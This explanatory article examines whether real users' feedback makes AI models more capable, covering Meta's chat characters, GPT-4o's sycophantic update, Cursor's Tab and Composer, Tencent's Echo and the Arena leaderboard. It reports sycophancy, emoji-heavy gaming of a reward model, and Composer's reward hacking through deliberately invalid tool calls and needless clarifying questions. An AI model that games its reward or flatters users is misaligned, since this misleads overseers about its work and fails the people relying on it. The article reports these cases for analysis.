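Meta developed seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after it. It put each of the later eight through an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the new model while others keep the old one. Each test lasted seven days. Nie and colleagues measured the breadth of engagement, meaning how regularly the average user came back during the week, and its depth, meaning how much the people who came at all used the characters. They report each result as a percentage change:

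lift = 100 × (average with the new model / average with the old model − 1)

If people using the old model chatted on an average of 2 days out of 7, an 8.8% increase in breadth would raise that to about 2.2 days.

Seven of the eight releases raised both measures, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Meta assigned users at random, so the new releases very probably caused these gains. Some of the gains, however, came from a product feature. Version 9 could draw pictures on request, which raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only version. Version 10 also drew them unprompted and gained another 2.1%, partly through other improvements. Depth alone can mislead, because a model that drove away its least interested users would have a higher average among those who stayed.

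Users mainly contributed conversations. Trained annotators compared alternative replies to these conversations, and a reward model trained on those comparisons supplied the main reward. Nie and colleagues preferred annotators because users' signals remained noisy even after heavy filtering. OpenAI had divided the work in much the same way for InstructGPT.

Meta used reinforcement learning to train two copies of the same model, one on prompts from conversations with its latest model and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In an A/B test, the copy trained on the newer prompts had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth.

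The reward models also lost accuracy quickly on newer data. One trained on annotators' choices up to September 2024 matched 72.5% of the choices in its newest batch of data, but only 57.2% in the next batch, from October. When annotators chatted with a character themselves instead of reading old conversations, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, about chance level.

A popular product therefore helps a lab keep its training data current. But the lab could instead pay people to talk to each new version, as Meta did before the launch. Nie and colleagues don't compare fresh public conversations with fresh paid ones.

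The model became worse at hard tasks. Version 7 scored 50.5% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, against 68.0% for the Llama model it came from. Scores also fell from 86.0% to 66.6% on MBPP, which tests short programming tasks, and from 46.7% to 39.3% on GPQA, which tests graduate-level science. Public data did not cause these losses, because version 7 preceded the public launch. By then, Meta had run only small A/B tests of versions 2 to 4 on random online users. Training a model for sociable chat probably reduces these scores whoever supplies the data. Nie and colleagues give no benchmark scores for the later versions, so outsiders can't tell whether nine months of public data widened or narrowed the gap.

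The model's clearest gain in skill was in following a character's instructions. The share of replies that broke them fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. It had already reached 7.5% in version 7, so staff and annotators achieved most of the improvement without the public.

Public use made a clearer difference in Hindi. In many conversations on the live product, the model answered Hindi speakers in English. Meta trained on examples of this failure and collected extra comparisons to correct the reward model's bias towards English. The failure rate on a difficult test set dropped from 75% to 1.5%. This made the model more capable, though answering people in their own language is hardly a frontier skill.

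### When approval becomes the target

Meta also trained models to predict what users would do after a reply, such as continue the conversation within ten minutes, react with a heart or a thumb, or write a comment. In a small study, the predictions of thumbs-up and of continued conversation mostly agreed with the annotators' reward model about which version was better. Nie and colleagues still concluded that four biases made these predictions unfit for direct use as a reward in reinforcement learning.

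If a user asks a character to help plan a birthday party, a good first reply might be to ask how many guests are coming. But users seldom give a thumbs-up to a question and instead wait for the finished plan, so the predictor learns to favour long answers over useful questions. Users also tend to give a thumbs-up when they are saying goodbye. Replies at that point are full of thanks and good wishes, so the predictor learns to reward flattery.

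The other two biases come from the reply's context. Romantic role-play and image generation attract different proportions of positive and negative reactions, so the predictor can predict reactions well by recognising the activity and ignoring the quality of the reply. It can also pick up the user's mood from earlier turns. If the character has already delighted the user with a party theme, the predictor may give a high score to a dull suggestion about napkins.

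Meta therefore gave the two signals a smaller role, in a step called rejection sampling. A model writes several replies to a real prompt, and the next model learns to imitate the one that scores best. A flawed score can do less damage here because it only affects the choice among replies that an existing model would write anyway.

A reward based on annotators can also fail. Before each release, Meta checks how often its reward model prefers the new version's replies to the old version's. For successful versions, this rate was usually between 50% and 65%. Version 12 reached 70.7% on users' conversations, but in the A/B test breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. The model also used far more emojis. On conversations from Meta's own testers, the reward model preferred version 12 only 43.7% of the time, and Nie and colleagues now think they should have heeded that warning. They aim for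 about 60% and treat anything above 65% as suspicious.

Another team at Meta did use a reaction as a reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), it trained a model to predict "Love" reactions and combined that prediction with rewards for helpfulness and safety. Love reactions rose by 28% in live A/B tests, but the team also ran into reward hacking and had to balance the three rewards carefully. Love reactions measure popularity, so the increase doesn't show whether the model could do anything new.

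The best-known failure of this kind was OpenAI's 25 April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began restoring an earlier version on 28 April. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

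The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes weakened the influence of the primary reward signal. But OpenAI had also tried to make better use of memory and fresher data, and a news report, *OpenAI admits it screwed up testing its ‘sychophant-y’ ChatGPT update*, quotes the company as saying that all these efforts together could have played a part. OpenAI hasn't published an experiment that separates their effects.

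*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains how the sycophancy got through OpenAI's testing. The automated evaluations did not detect it, and OpenAI had told its human testers to focus on tone and style without mentioning sycophancy. Some testers still felt the model was slightly "off", but users in A/B tests liked it, and OpenAI released it.

The A/B tests were a poor safeguard because they relied on much the same judgement as the reward. People who like flattery enough to click on it will probably also prefer the flattering model in a test. In its first statement, reproduced on its community forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Meta's seven-day tests could have the same weakness, since a week is too short to show whether people will tire of a companion or come to depend on it.

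Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thinks that including thumbs-up data at all is risky. OpenAI says the signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Both can be right, since engineers can use a thumbs-down to find a fault without using it as a training signal.

### Are written complaints too noisy to learn from?

Noise alone needn't ruin training data. When Meta had three annotators judge the same pairs of replies, they often disagreed. But a reward model trained on one randomly chosen opinion per pair was about 71% accurate, the same as one trained only on pairs where all three agreed. Random disagreements tend to cancel out in a large dataset, whereas the biases in users' clicks remain because they push many users in the same direction.

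Researchers disagree about whether written complaints make better training data than clicks. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) had GPT-4o-mini answer real requests that had drawn a complaint, once with the complaint and once without it. They trained two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 answers of one kind or the other. As a control, they trained both models on GPT-4o-mini's answers to randomly chosen requests.

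The table gives their results for requests from WildChat. MT-Bench has 80 short questions that people wrote for the test, while WildBench has longer and harder requests from real users. A stronger model grades the answers in both.

| Training answers | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
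| Requests that drew a complaint, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Requests that drew a complaint, complaint shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Showing the complaint improved both models on the short questions in MT-Bench but made both worse on the harder ones in WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants, and that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes follows such instructions less closely. With a second collection, LMSYS, only one of the two models improved on MT-Bench, and both again got worse on WildBench.

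Praise was an even less reliable guide. Much of the praise in LMSYS came from users who were trying to get round a model's safety rules and encouraged it when it complied. Liu and colleagues also tried simply making praised answers more likely and criticised ones less likely. That helped Mistral but lowered Vicuna's WildBench score from 26.0 to between 21 and 24.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) reply in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that feedback works but automated graders don't detect the improvement. They had models revise faulty answers with and without the user's feedback. For some tests they planted the faults themselves, for example by changing an instruction to delete a website's inactive accounts into one to delete every account. For others they took 1,000 complaints from real conversations, keeping only those that would apply to anyone who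 asked the same question.

On the real conversations, Gemini 3 Flash, a large model, resolved 89% of problems with feedback and 70% without it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B resolved 53% with feedback and 26% without. Don-Yehiya and colleagues then had a stronger model compare the revisions made with and without feedback, but did not tell it what the user had complained about. When only the revision made with feedback had solved the problem, the stronger model preferred that revision in 34% of cases for Gemini and 54% for Qwen.

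They also found that a model was worse at grading the mistakes it couldn't fix alone. Gemini 3 Flash recognised the correct revision 88% of the time when it could have fixed the mistake unaided, and 72% of the time when it had needed feedback. If this holds more widely, users are most useful to a lab where its models can neither correct an error nor notice it.

But Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether models could revise their answers, not whether training on feedback improved them. A model that repairs an answer after reading a complaint hasn't necessarily learned anything it can use for the next person. The scoring on real conversations was also shaky. When people checked the automatic verdicts on whether a problem had been solved, their agreement was only 0.24 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.81 for the planted faults. The test on real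 conversations also favours feedback almost by design, because it checks whether the revision did what the user asked, and only one of the two revisions was written by a model that had read the request. The test shows that models can act on complaints, but not whether the complaints were right.

Some of Liu and colleagues' results support the criticism of graders. On LMSYS, a reward model given only the original request scored the answer written with the complaint above the one written without it in only 19% of cases. Adding the complaint to the reward model's input raised the figure to 48%. Feedback can therefore look harmful when the grader lacks information about what the user wanted. But 48% still shows no advantage from using the complaint, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't retrain Liu's models to test whether better grading would eliminate the losses on WildBench.

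Part of the trouble may be that a single user message mixes different kinds of feedback. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, split each message into parts and sort them by how widely they apply. A correction of a factual error applies to every answer to that question. A request for an analogy about kitchens applies to one user on one occasion, and a sudden request for a poem provides no information about the earlier answer. Qwen3-8B classified only 19% of the parts from real conversations as corrections that every good answer needed, 43% as optional refinements, and 38% as containing nothing to learn.

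Li and colleagues trained the model's default behaviour on the corrections alone. A separate add-on learned when to refine an answer and when to leave it unchanged. After training on 15,000 pieces of real feedback, Ministral 3, an open model with 14 billion parameters, gained 3.8 points on IFEval, the test of following explicit instructions, and 2.5 on AlpacaEval. Its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, fell by only 0.1 points.

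Li and colleagues point out that the conversations included little of the knowledge-heavy reasoning that MMLU-Pro tests. So the flat score is weak evidence about what would happen if a lab trained on specialists' corrections to hard answers. Li and colleagues also found fully usable feedback in only 50% of real tasks, compared with 97% of tasks with simulated users. A lab would probably get a smaller gain in reasoning from its ordinary customers than Jin and colleagues found, because that gain depended on simulated users who could point to the faulty step.

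### What ordinary users can judge

A user's reaction can reflect only what the user knows. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested the consequences by having very small models work for simulated users by day and training them each night on the attempts that seemed to have gone well. In the first setting, an imitation online shop, the user could see whether the model had bought the right product. When a model trained on attempts selected by their true results, its score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week.

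Kongsilp then had a separate model, the reader, judge each attempt from the user's words. An early version scored polite thanks as approval. When one shopper warmly thanked the model for trying, though it had bought nothing, the reader gave the attempt full marks. Three of five models collapsed after a first night with one to three lessons like that. With a stricter reader, which first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, four of five models stayed close to the ideal result for two weeks. Their scores then fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although their lessons remained mostly correct, and Kongsilp couldn't establish why.

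The second setting was a customer-service test in which customers couldn't see the company's database, so they sincerely thanked the agent for cancelling a flight it hadn't cancelled. The reader understood the thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. Over 30 days, the share of test tasks completed by the larger of the two models, with 1.7 billion parameters, fell from 23% to 4%. Models that learned only from true successes also declined, to 13%, so learning from failures mistaken for successes can't account for the whole decline.

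These models are tiny, with only three in each group, and a large lab would test a model before releasing it. A better model could also distinguish politeness from approval more reliably. But however well a model interpreted customers' reactions, a lab could not learn from them that the flight was still booked.

Ordinary users can judge whether an answer is too long, has the right tone, is in their language and does what they asked. They know best what they meant. They can also judge results they see for themselves, such as whether a recipe worked or a printer started printing again, though often only after the conversation has ended. Programmers have an advantage because they can run the code. The experiments on real feedback fit this list fairly well, since their gains were mainly in engagement, instruction-following and the general quality of answers.

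Most users can't tell whether a long proof has a gap, a legal precedent exists or a diagnosis is correct. They may also misjudge how a model's advice affects them, as the flattering version of GPT-4o suggests. Votes in comparison arenas have the same limits when voters can't check the answer. Some users are mathematicians, lawyers or doctors who could spot these errors, but a thumbs-down from an expert looks the same as one from anybody else. To learn from it, a lab would have to find out who clicked and why, or pay an expert to check the answer.

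## Has use by programmers made coding models better?

If user feedback can teach models hard skills, it is most likely to do so in coding. When code that a programmer accepted from a model fails, the programmer changes or deletes it, which gives the company that makes the editor implicit feedback. Programmers are also responsible for the finished program, so they have a reason to correct mistakes that a casual ChatGPT user might let pass.

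The most detailed public accounts come from Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, which SpaceX bought in August 2026 and has since renamed Grok Build. Cursor has used its users' behaviour to train both Tab, a kind of model that suggests the next small edit, and Composer, a kind that works on whole tasks.

### Learning when to suggest nothing

Cursor Tab runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor. If its confidence is high enough, it shows a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. It handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to Jain (2025) in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*.

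Wrong suggestions distract programmers, and sometimes even a perfect model couldn't predict what the programmer will do next. One remedy is a separate filter. A programmer who reverse-engineered GitHub's rival assistant, Copilot, in 2022 found a small model that scored each situation on 11 features, such as the programming language, and suppressed suggestions when the score fell below 15%. Cursor instead trained Tab itself to make no suggestion when one would probably be wrong.

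Jain explains the method with a simplified reward. Tab earns 0.75 for a suggestion the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one the programmer rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, then

expected reward = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Tab should show a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance, because its average reward is 0.15, but not one with a 10% chance, because its average reward is −0.15. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's length and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

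This training needs on-policy data, which here means users' reactions to the current version of the model. Cursor therefore releases each new version, collects reactions to it and takes the next training step. In September 2025, this cycle took between one and a half and two hours.

The resulting Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The improvement was in the number of rejected suggestions. If the old model made 1,000 suggestions and programmers accepted 300, the new one would make 790 in the same situations and programmers would accept about 303. Rejections would fall from 700 to about 487. Tab became much less annoying, but these figures don't show that it could write anything it couldn't write before.

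*The road to better completions* explains that focusing heavily on the acceptance rate could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub therefore began to optimise also for the number of characters that programmers accept and then keep. Its new Copilot model raised that number by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. The number of kept characters is harder to inflate with trivial suggestions, but programmers can still keep code with bugs.

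### A new Composer every five hours

Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, mainly in simulated sessions. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a second stage that uses real sessions. They argue that a simulator can copy the programmer's computer quite faithfully but not the programmer, who gives vague instructions, interrupts and changes course.

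Each cycle starts with programmers using the current version in the product. Cursor's software records how they respond, and Cursor turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards, which the training procedure uses to adjust all the model's weights. Before releasing the new version, Cursor tests it to check that it hasn't become worse at something else. The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data come from the version in training or the one just before it.

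Jackson and colleagues report an A/B test on Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| Programmer sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

The results are reported without starting values, margins of error or the number of training cycles. If the changes are relative and programmers had been keeping 80 edits out of 100, they would now keep about 82. That would be a real gain for a heavily used product. But waiting time also fell by a tenth, which may have put some programmers in a better mood. Keeping more edits also doesn't prove that the model can handle harder work.

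A model also learns less from a real session than from a simulated one. In simulation, Cursor can have the model attempt the same task many times and compare the results. A real programmer usually sees only one attempt, so a mediocre answer can look good because the request was easy. Jackson and colleagues say the signal is noisy and training needs large batches before any progress shows, which favours companies with many users.

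### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Training Composer on live use led to two kinds of reward hacking. One involved tool calls, which Composer must issue in the correct format to read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a penalty. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting the invalid calls as failures.

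The other trick was harder to spot because programmers do want clarifying questions when a request is ambiguous. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, and it learned to avoid losing points by asking a question instead of making a risky edit. If, for illustration, a good edit scores 1, a bad one scores −1 and a question scores 0, then an edit with a 40% chance of success scores −0.2 on average, so asking is better. The share of replies containing edits would have fallen steeply, but Cursor noticed the problem and changed the reward, and the share stabilised.

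Similar behaviour is useful in Tab, because programmers lose little when it withholds a suggestion they didn't ask for. When they give Composer a task, however, they want it done.

Jackson and colleagues think cheating is harder to get away with in real use, because people trying to get work done will object, whereas in simulation a model that cheats just gets a higher score. They treat each hack as a bug report on the training system. But users' objections help only if they affect the reward. Cursor's data pipeline was discarding the broken calls, and Cursor's own monitoring caught the needless questions.

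### Recovering the code that programmers keep

A programmer's correction can be more useful than a yes or no, because it contains the right answer. The Chinese company Tencent has tried to recover those answers from CodeBuddy, its coding assistant. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for the code the programmer ended up with and ignores the editing steps.

Each request to CodeBuddy includes the text before and after the cursor, and Echo uses these two blocks as anchors. Suppose the cursor is between the first line and the closing bracket of an empty function. CodeBuddy suggests a loop, and the programmer deletes half of it and writes something else. The editor keeps sending the latest text, so Echo can track changes between the anchors. When the programmer opens another file or changes one of the anchors, Echo treats the text then between them as the finished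 answer.

That answer is often too long, because the programmer may have gone on to write several more steps. A larger language model, the teacher, cuts it to the part that would have been a useful suggestion at the time. Another language-model check removes samples with faulty syntax, passwords or malicious patterns, and those where its result differs from the record on whether the assistant should have suggested anything. Tencent then reduces the number of very short samples, such as closing brackets, and very long ones, and adds more of medium length. The coding model, which has about 7 billion parameters, learns to produce the remaining answers directly.

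Over five months, the acceptance rate inside Tencent Cloud rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The assistant's share of all code written rose much less, from 35.2% to 38.3%. This pattern could arise if the model had learned to make fewer or shorter suggestions, as Tab did, and Echo's training data include examples in which the right response is no suggestion. But Dong and colleagues don't report how many suggestions each version made, and they play down standard coding benchmarks as unrepresentative of real work. The increase in acceptance is large, but it is little evidence of whether the model can solve harder problems.

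It is also unclear how much the users contributed to the improvement. Dong and colleagues say the teacher only trims and formats code, without changing its logic. But choosing where a suggestion should end is a skill, and the coding model learns it from the teacher. Tencent reports a comparison with a model trained on static human data. To isolate the users' contribution, it could have trained a second model on ordinary code from its archives, processed by the same teacher and filters.

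Tencent also improved how it extracted, trimmed, filtered and mixed its data during those five months, while the main experiments used a fixed set of 50,000 samples. CodeBuddy had more than 10,000 daily users who made an average of 273 requests each, or about 2.7 million requests a day in total. The training set was less than 2% of one day's traffic. Better processing of a small sample seems to have mattered more than a growing supply of data.

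Dong and colleagues claim that more data would keep helping, because they saw no plateau when training on 30,000 to 200,000 samples. Some points fell off the trend, which they attribute to unstable training. The test covered only Python and measured how closely the model's text overlapped with reference answers, not whether the code worked. It also doesn't show whether the gains would continue at much larger scales, such as 200 million samples.

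The main training data came from users who worked at Tencent Cloud. When Tencent gave the model to outside users, their acceptance rate rose from 25.01% to 37.55%, a gain at least as large as the one inside the company. For code completion, data from a big company's own programmers may be varied enough to train a model that also works for programmers elsewhere.

### What Composer owes to Kimi and to simulation

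Composer was already good at programming before feedback from real use improved it. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains more fully where such skill comes from. Cursor started with Kimi K2.5, a model with about a trillion parameters whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released for others to use. Cursor continued the model's pre-training on a large amount of text, mostly code, and then applied reinforcement learning to coding tasks in simulated Cursor sessions.

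The table shows scores on Cursor's own test and two public ones, all measured with Cursor's software.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 |

Composer 2 scored 25 points higher than its starting model on CursorBench, 14 higher on Terminal-Bench and 9 higher on SWE-bench Multilingual. The SWE-bench Multilingual gain nearly disappears if the starting model's score is taken to be the 73.0 that Kimi's developers reported using their own software. Cursor's additional training clearly made the model better, especially at the kind of work Cursor's customers use it for.

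The report describes a smaller experiment in which Cursor gave three copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model different amounts of extra pre-training, then put each through identical reinforcement learning. The copies that had learned to predict code better also earned higher rewards afterwards. This is some evidence that part of what reinforcement learning appears to achieve depends on the extra pre-training before it. During Composer 2's reinforcement learning, the average attempt improved, and so did the best of several attempts at the same task. If training had only made the model choose more consistently among solutions it could already find, the best attempt should have stayed about the same. Cursor's researchers conclude that the model came to solve problems it had previously missed, which is much closer to a gain in frontier capability than a higher acceptance rate is.

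Cursor's results don't isolate a gain from users' feedback. Users influenced the work indirectly, because Cursor chose training tasks to match the most common uses of its product. It also copied the product's tools into the simulator and added rewards for coding style and communication. Cursor's benchmark, CursorBench, comes from its own engineers' work. The median task requires changing 181 lines of code, against 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench, and its description is only 390 characters long. A lab with no customers but many programmers could build a similar test, though it might choose the wrong mix of tasks.

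These scores can't be compared directly with the 2.28% rise in surviving edits, because they measure different things. Still, every large gain on hard coding tasks that Cursor has documented comes with a strong base model, more pre-training and simulated practice. The gains it attributes to live feedback are changes of a few per cent in how programmers respond. GPT-5.4 also scored slightly higher than Composer 2 on Cursor's own test, so Cursor's feedback loop gave it no decisive lead. This doesn't show what a lab without users could do, because OpenAI also has many programmers among its customers.

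### Who may train on the edits

SpaceX nevertheless bought Cursor for $60 billion in August 2026, six months after absorbing Elon Musk's AI company xAI. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout*, SpaceX and Cursor had announced a partnership in April that gave SpaceX the option to buy the company, which it exercised in June. Semafor's *SpaceX wins big with Cursor* noted that xAI's Grok models had historically been weak at coding and predicted that Cursor's "vast swaths of data" would help them compete with Anthropic and OpenAI. But SpaceX was also paying for customers, staff and a successful product, so the price doesn't show what the data alone were worth.

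The training had begun before the sale closed. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that SpaceX's AI division had released Grok 4.5, "trained alongside Cursor", and that the company claimed the model beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on several benchmarks. According to *Four months before the deal closed, the data was already moving*, a post on the personal blog onyxdigital, Cursor said the joint training used trillions of tokens of its data. If that is accurate, Grok 4.5 is probably the largest known attempt to improve a general model with records of programmers' work.

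Grok 4.5 is a poor test of whether use by programmers improves coding models, though, because any of several other inputs could explain much of its improvement. The New Indian Express' *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5* lists inputs including better filtering of the training data, tens of thousands of new Nvidia chips and reinforcement learning on hundreds of thousands of software and technical tasks.

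Cursor's records also raise a question of ownership, because the editor offers models from several companies. When a programmer keeps an edit written by Claude, the record contains both the user's feedback and Anthropic's output. A rival that trained on many such records would be distilling Claude, which means training its own model to imitate Claude's answers, and programmers would already have picked out the good ones. The blog doesn't specify what the trillions of tokens contained, so they may not include any such edits.

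On 28 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November. It wrote that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. Both OpenAI's post and Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* report that Musk admitted under oath that xAI trained models on OpenAI's output. OpenAI regards that as a violation of its terms, and says xAI's own terms are similar.

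The cutoff never happened, because OpenAI extended access when the deadline arrived. On 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement. The agreement keeps OpenAI's models in the renamed editor, adds the more powerful Astra models and strengthens protections on the use of OpenAI's outputs, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI credited technical progress by the two teams as well as the new terms.

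The dispute shows that OpenAI takes distillation seriously, but not that it feared losing feedback from Cursor's users. Cursor's chief executive said OpenAI served only 5% of the tool's customers. The restrictions limit what SpaceX gains from owning the editor. SpaceX can learn freely from programmers' reactions to Grok and Composer, but they cover only part of the product's use and may leave out the hardest tasks handled by the strongest models.

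### Longer tasks, fewer verdicts

Most requests to Composer are still short, and Cursor usually gets a reaction within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for longer and return to the programmer only every few hours. Feedback will then be rarer but "crisper", in their word, because the programmer will judge a finished result instead of one edit out of context.

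If a programmer who used to react to 40 small edits a day now gives an agent two long tasks instead, Cursor receives a twentieth as many reactions. Each reaction carries more information about whether the agent can plan, recover from mistakes and finish a job, which hard tasks require. But it is also harder to learn from. If an agent takes 300 steps and the programmer rejects the result, it is hard to tell which steps caused the failure. Dong and colleagues expect the same difficulty when projects last for days or weeks. In simulation, Composer 2's training gives every step in a chain of work the same final reward and compares many attempts to find which habits help. That method is hard to use with real customers, because few would let an agent try their six-hour task a dozen times.

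Long tasks can also outlast Cursor's five-hour release cycle. By the time a six-hour task ends, Cursor may have replaced the version that started it, so the feedback is about an older model. Cursor could release new versions less often, but it would then learn more slowly.

A programmer who has delegated a whole feature may also read less of the code. Dong and colleagues already worry that the code programmers keep is sometimes a "compromise", such as a quick workaround, rather than the best answer. If an agent changes 2,000 lines and the tests pass, the programmer may merge the changes after a glance, and the record will look the same as if they had checked every line.

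## Do public comparison arenas improve models or only their rankings?

A company without a popular product can still put its models before the public in a comparison arena. The best known began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena and is now a company called Arena. Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by its scores. A lab that climbs the ranking may have built a more capable model, but it may also have learned what voters like or entered so many versions that one scored well by chance.

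### How votes become a rating

On Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one of them or for a tie. The site shows the models' names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes by people who already know the names don't affect the ranking. Arena calculates every model's rating from all the votes at once, using the same Bradley–Terry formula as a reward model. A 400-point lead means ten wins for every loss.

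Suppose three models meet in 100 votes per pair, with no ties:

| Pair | Votes | Win rate predicted by the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55–45 | 53% |
| A against C | 60–40 | 62% |
| B against C | 60–40 | 58% |

If C's rating is set at 1,000, the best fit gives B 1,059 and A 1,082. A won 55 of its 100 votes against B, but these ratings predict only 53. The prediction is lower because A and B did equally well against C, which suggests that they are close.

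A 10-point rating lead gives an expected win rate of 51.4%, which someone using both models would hardly notice. Distinguishing that rate from 50% with 95% confidence takes about 4,600 votes comparing the two models directly. The April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* allows a model to enter the ranking after 1,000 votes, though Arena typically collects more. At 1,000 votes, the model's rating is still uncertain by about 20 points in either direction.

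Voters tend to favour long, neatly formatted answers, so Arena has a correction called style control. It adds terms to the formula for differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold phrases:

log-odds that A wins = (rating of A − rating of B) + w × (difference in length) + similar terms for formatting

If longer answers tend to win regardless of which model writes them, the fit assigns that advantage to the style coefficients, w, instead of to the models' ratings. When the organisers introduced style control in August 2024, length mattered far more than formatting. Two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. But the correction can't distinguish padding from a longer answer that explains more, and it doesn't adjust for flattery or false confidence.

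### What a lab gets and what it pays

Arena ranks models publicly, but it can also privately test a lab's unreleased models, which appear on the site under codenames. It tests each model until the rating settles or the lab withdraws it, then gives the lab the results and removes the model. A lab may test several versions and release only its favourite.

Arena also gives these labs conversation data "to help them improve their models", after using automated tools to remove personal information. Its *Privacy Policy* is broader, and allows it to give prompts, votes and other user content to developers whose models appear on the site, for "evaluating, improving, and developing" their products. The *Terms of Use Agreement* gives Arena a permanent licence that lets it earn money from what users type. Arena also publishes some prompts and votes for anyone to use.

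Arena charges labs and businesses for AI Evaluations, a service it launched in September 2025. Customers get a detailed analysis of users' judgements, representative samples of the feedback and guaranteed delivery times. The documents cited here don't give a price. When LMArena announced the service, it promised "flexible pricing" to support open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) and non-profit institutions. It also promised to evaluate every model by the same method, which is important because its customers appear in its ranking. LMArena (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the labs it works with.

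In October 2026, Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Its annualised revenue had grown from $30 million in January to more than $100 million. For comparison, Mercor and Handshake's AI training business, which supply people to train AI, each had annualised revenue of about $1 billion, according to The Next Web (2026). Labs evidently find the public's votes worth paying for, but a lab might want them only to make its product more popular.

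### The case against the leaderboard

The most detailed criticism is *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which combines records of 2 million votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes in the arena, and the team began the study after noticing that visitors saw Cohere's model less often than rival models.

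Singh and colleagues found 27 private model versions from Meta on the main arena shortly before it released Llama 4, and 43 when they included the arena for images. Google had 10. They identified the developers by asking each anonymous model who had made it, so they may have misattributed a few.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. On some days, a single OpenAI or Google model took part in up to 34% of the contests. The highest figure for Reka, a small developer, was 3.3%. Developers who run their own models see every prompt the arena sends them, while those whose models run on someone else's servers often had to rely on public data or ask for 20% of the data on their models.

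To estimate the effect of training on arena data, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on equal amounts of data but varied the share that came from the arena. They tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult arena prompts. For ArenaHard, GPT-4o judged the copies' answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of training data from the arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
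|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Arena data more than doubled the win rate on arena prompts but didn't improve the exam score. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are specific to the arena, and warn that labs may be overfitting, or learning its peculiarities. Of the prompts sent in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, so a lab with one month's prompts has seen part of the next month's test.

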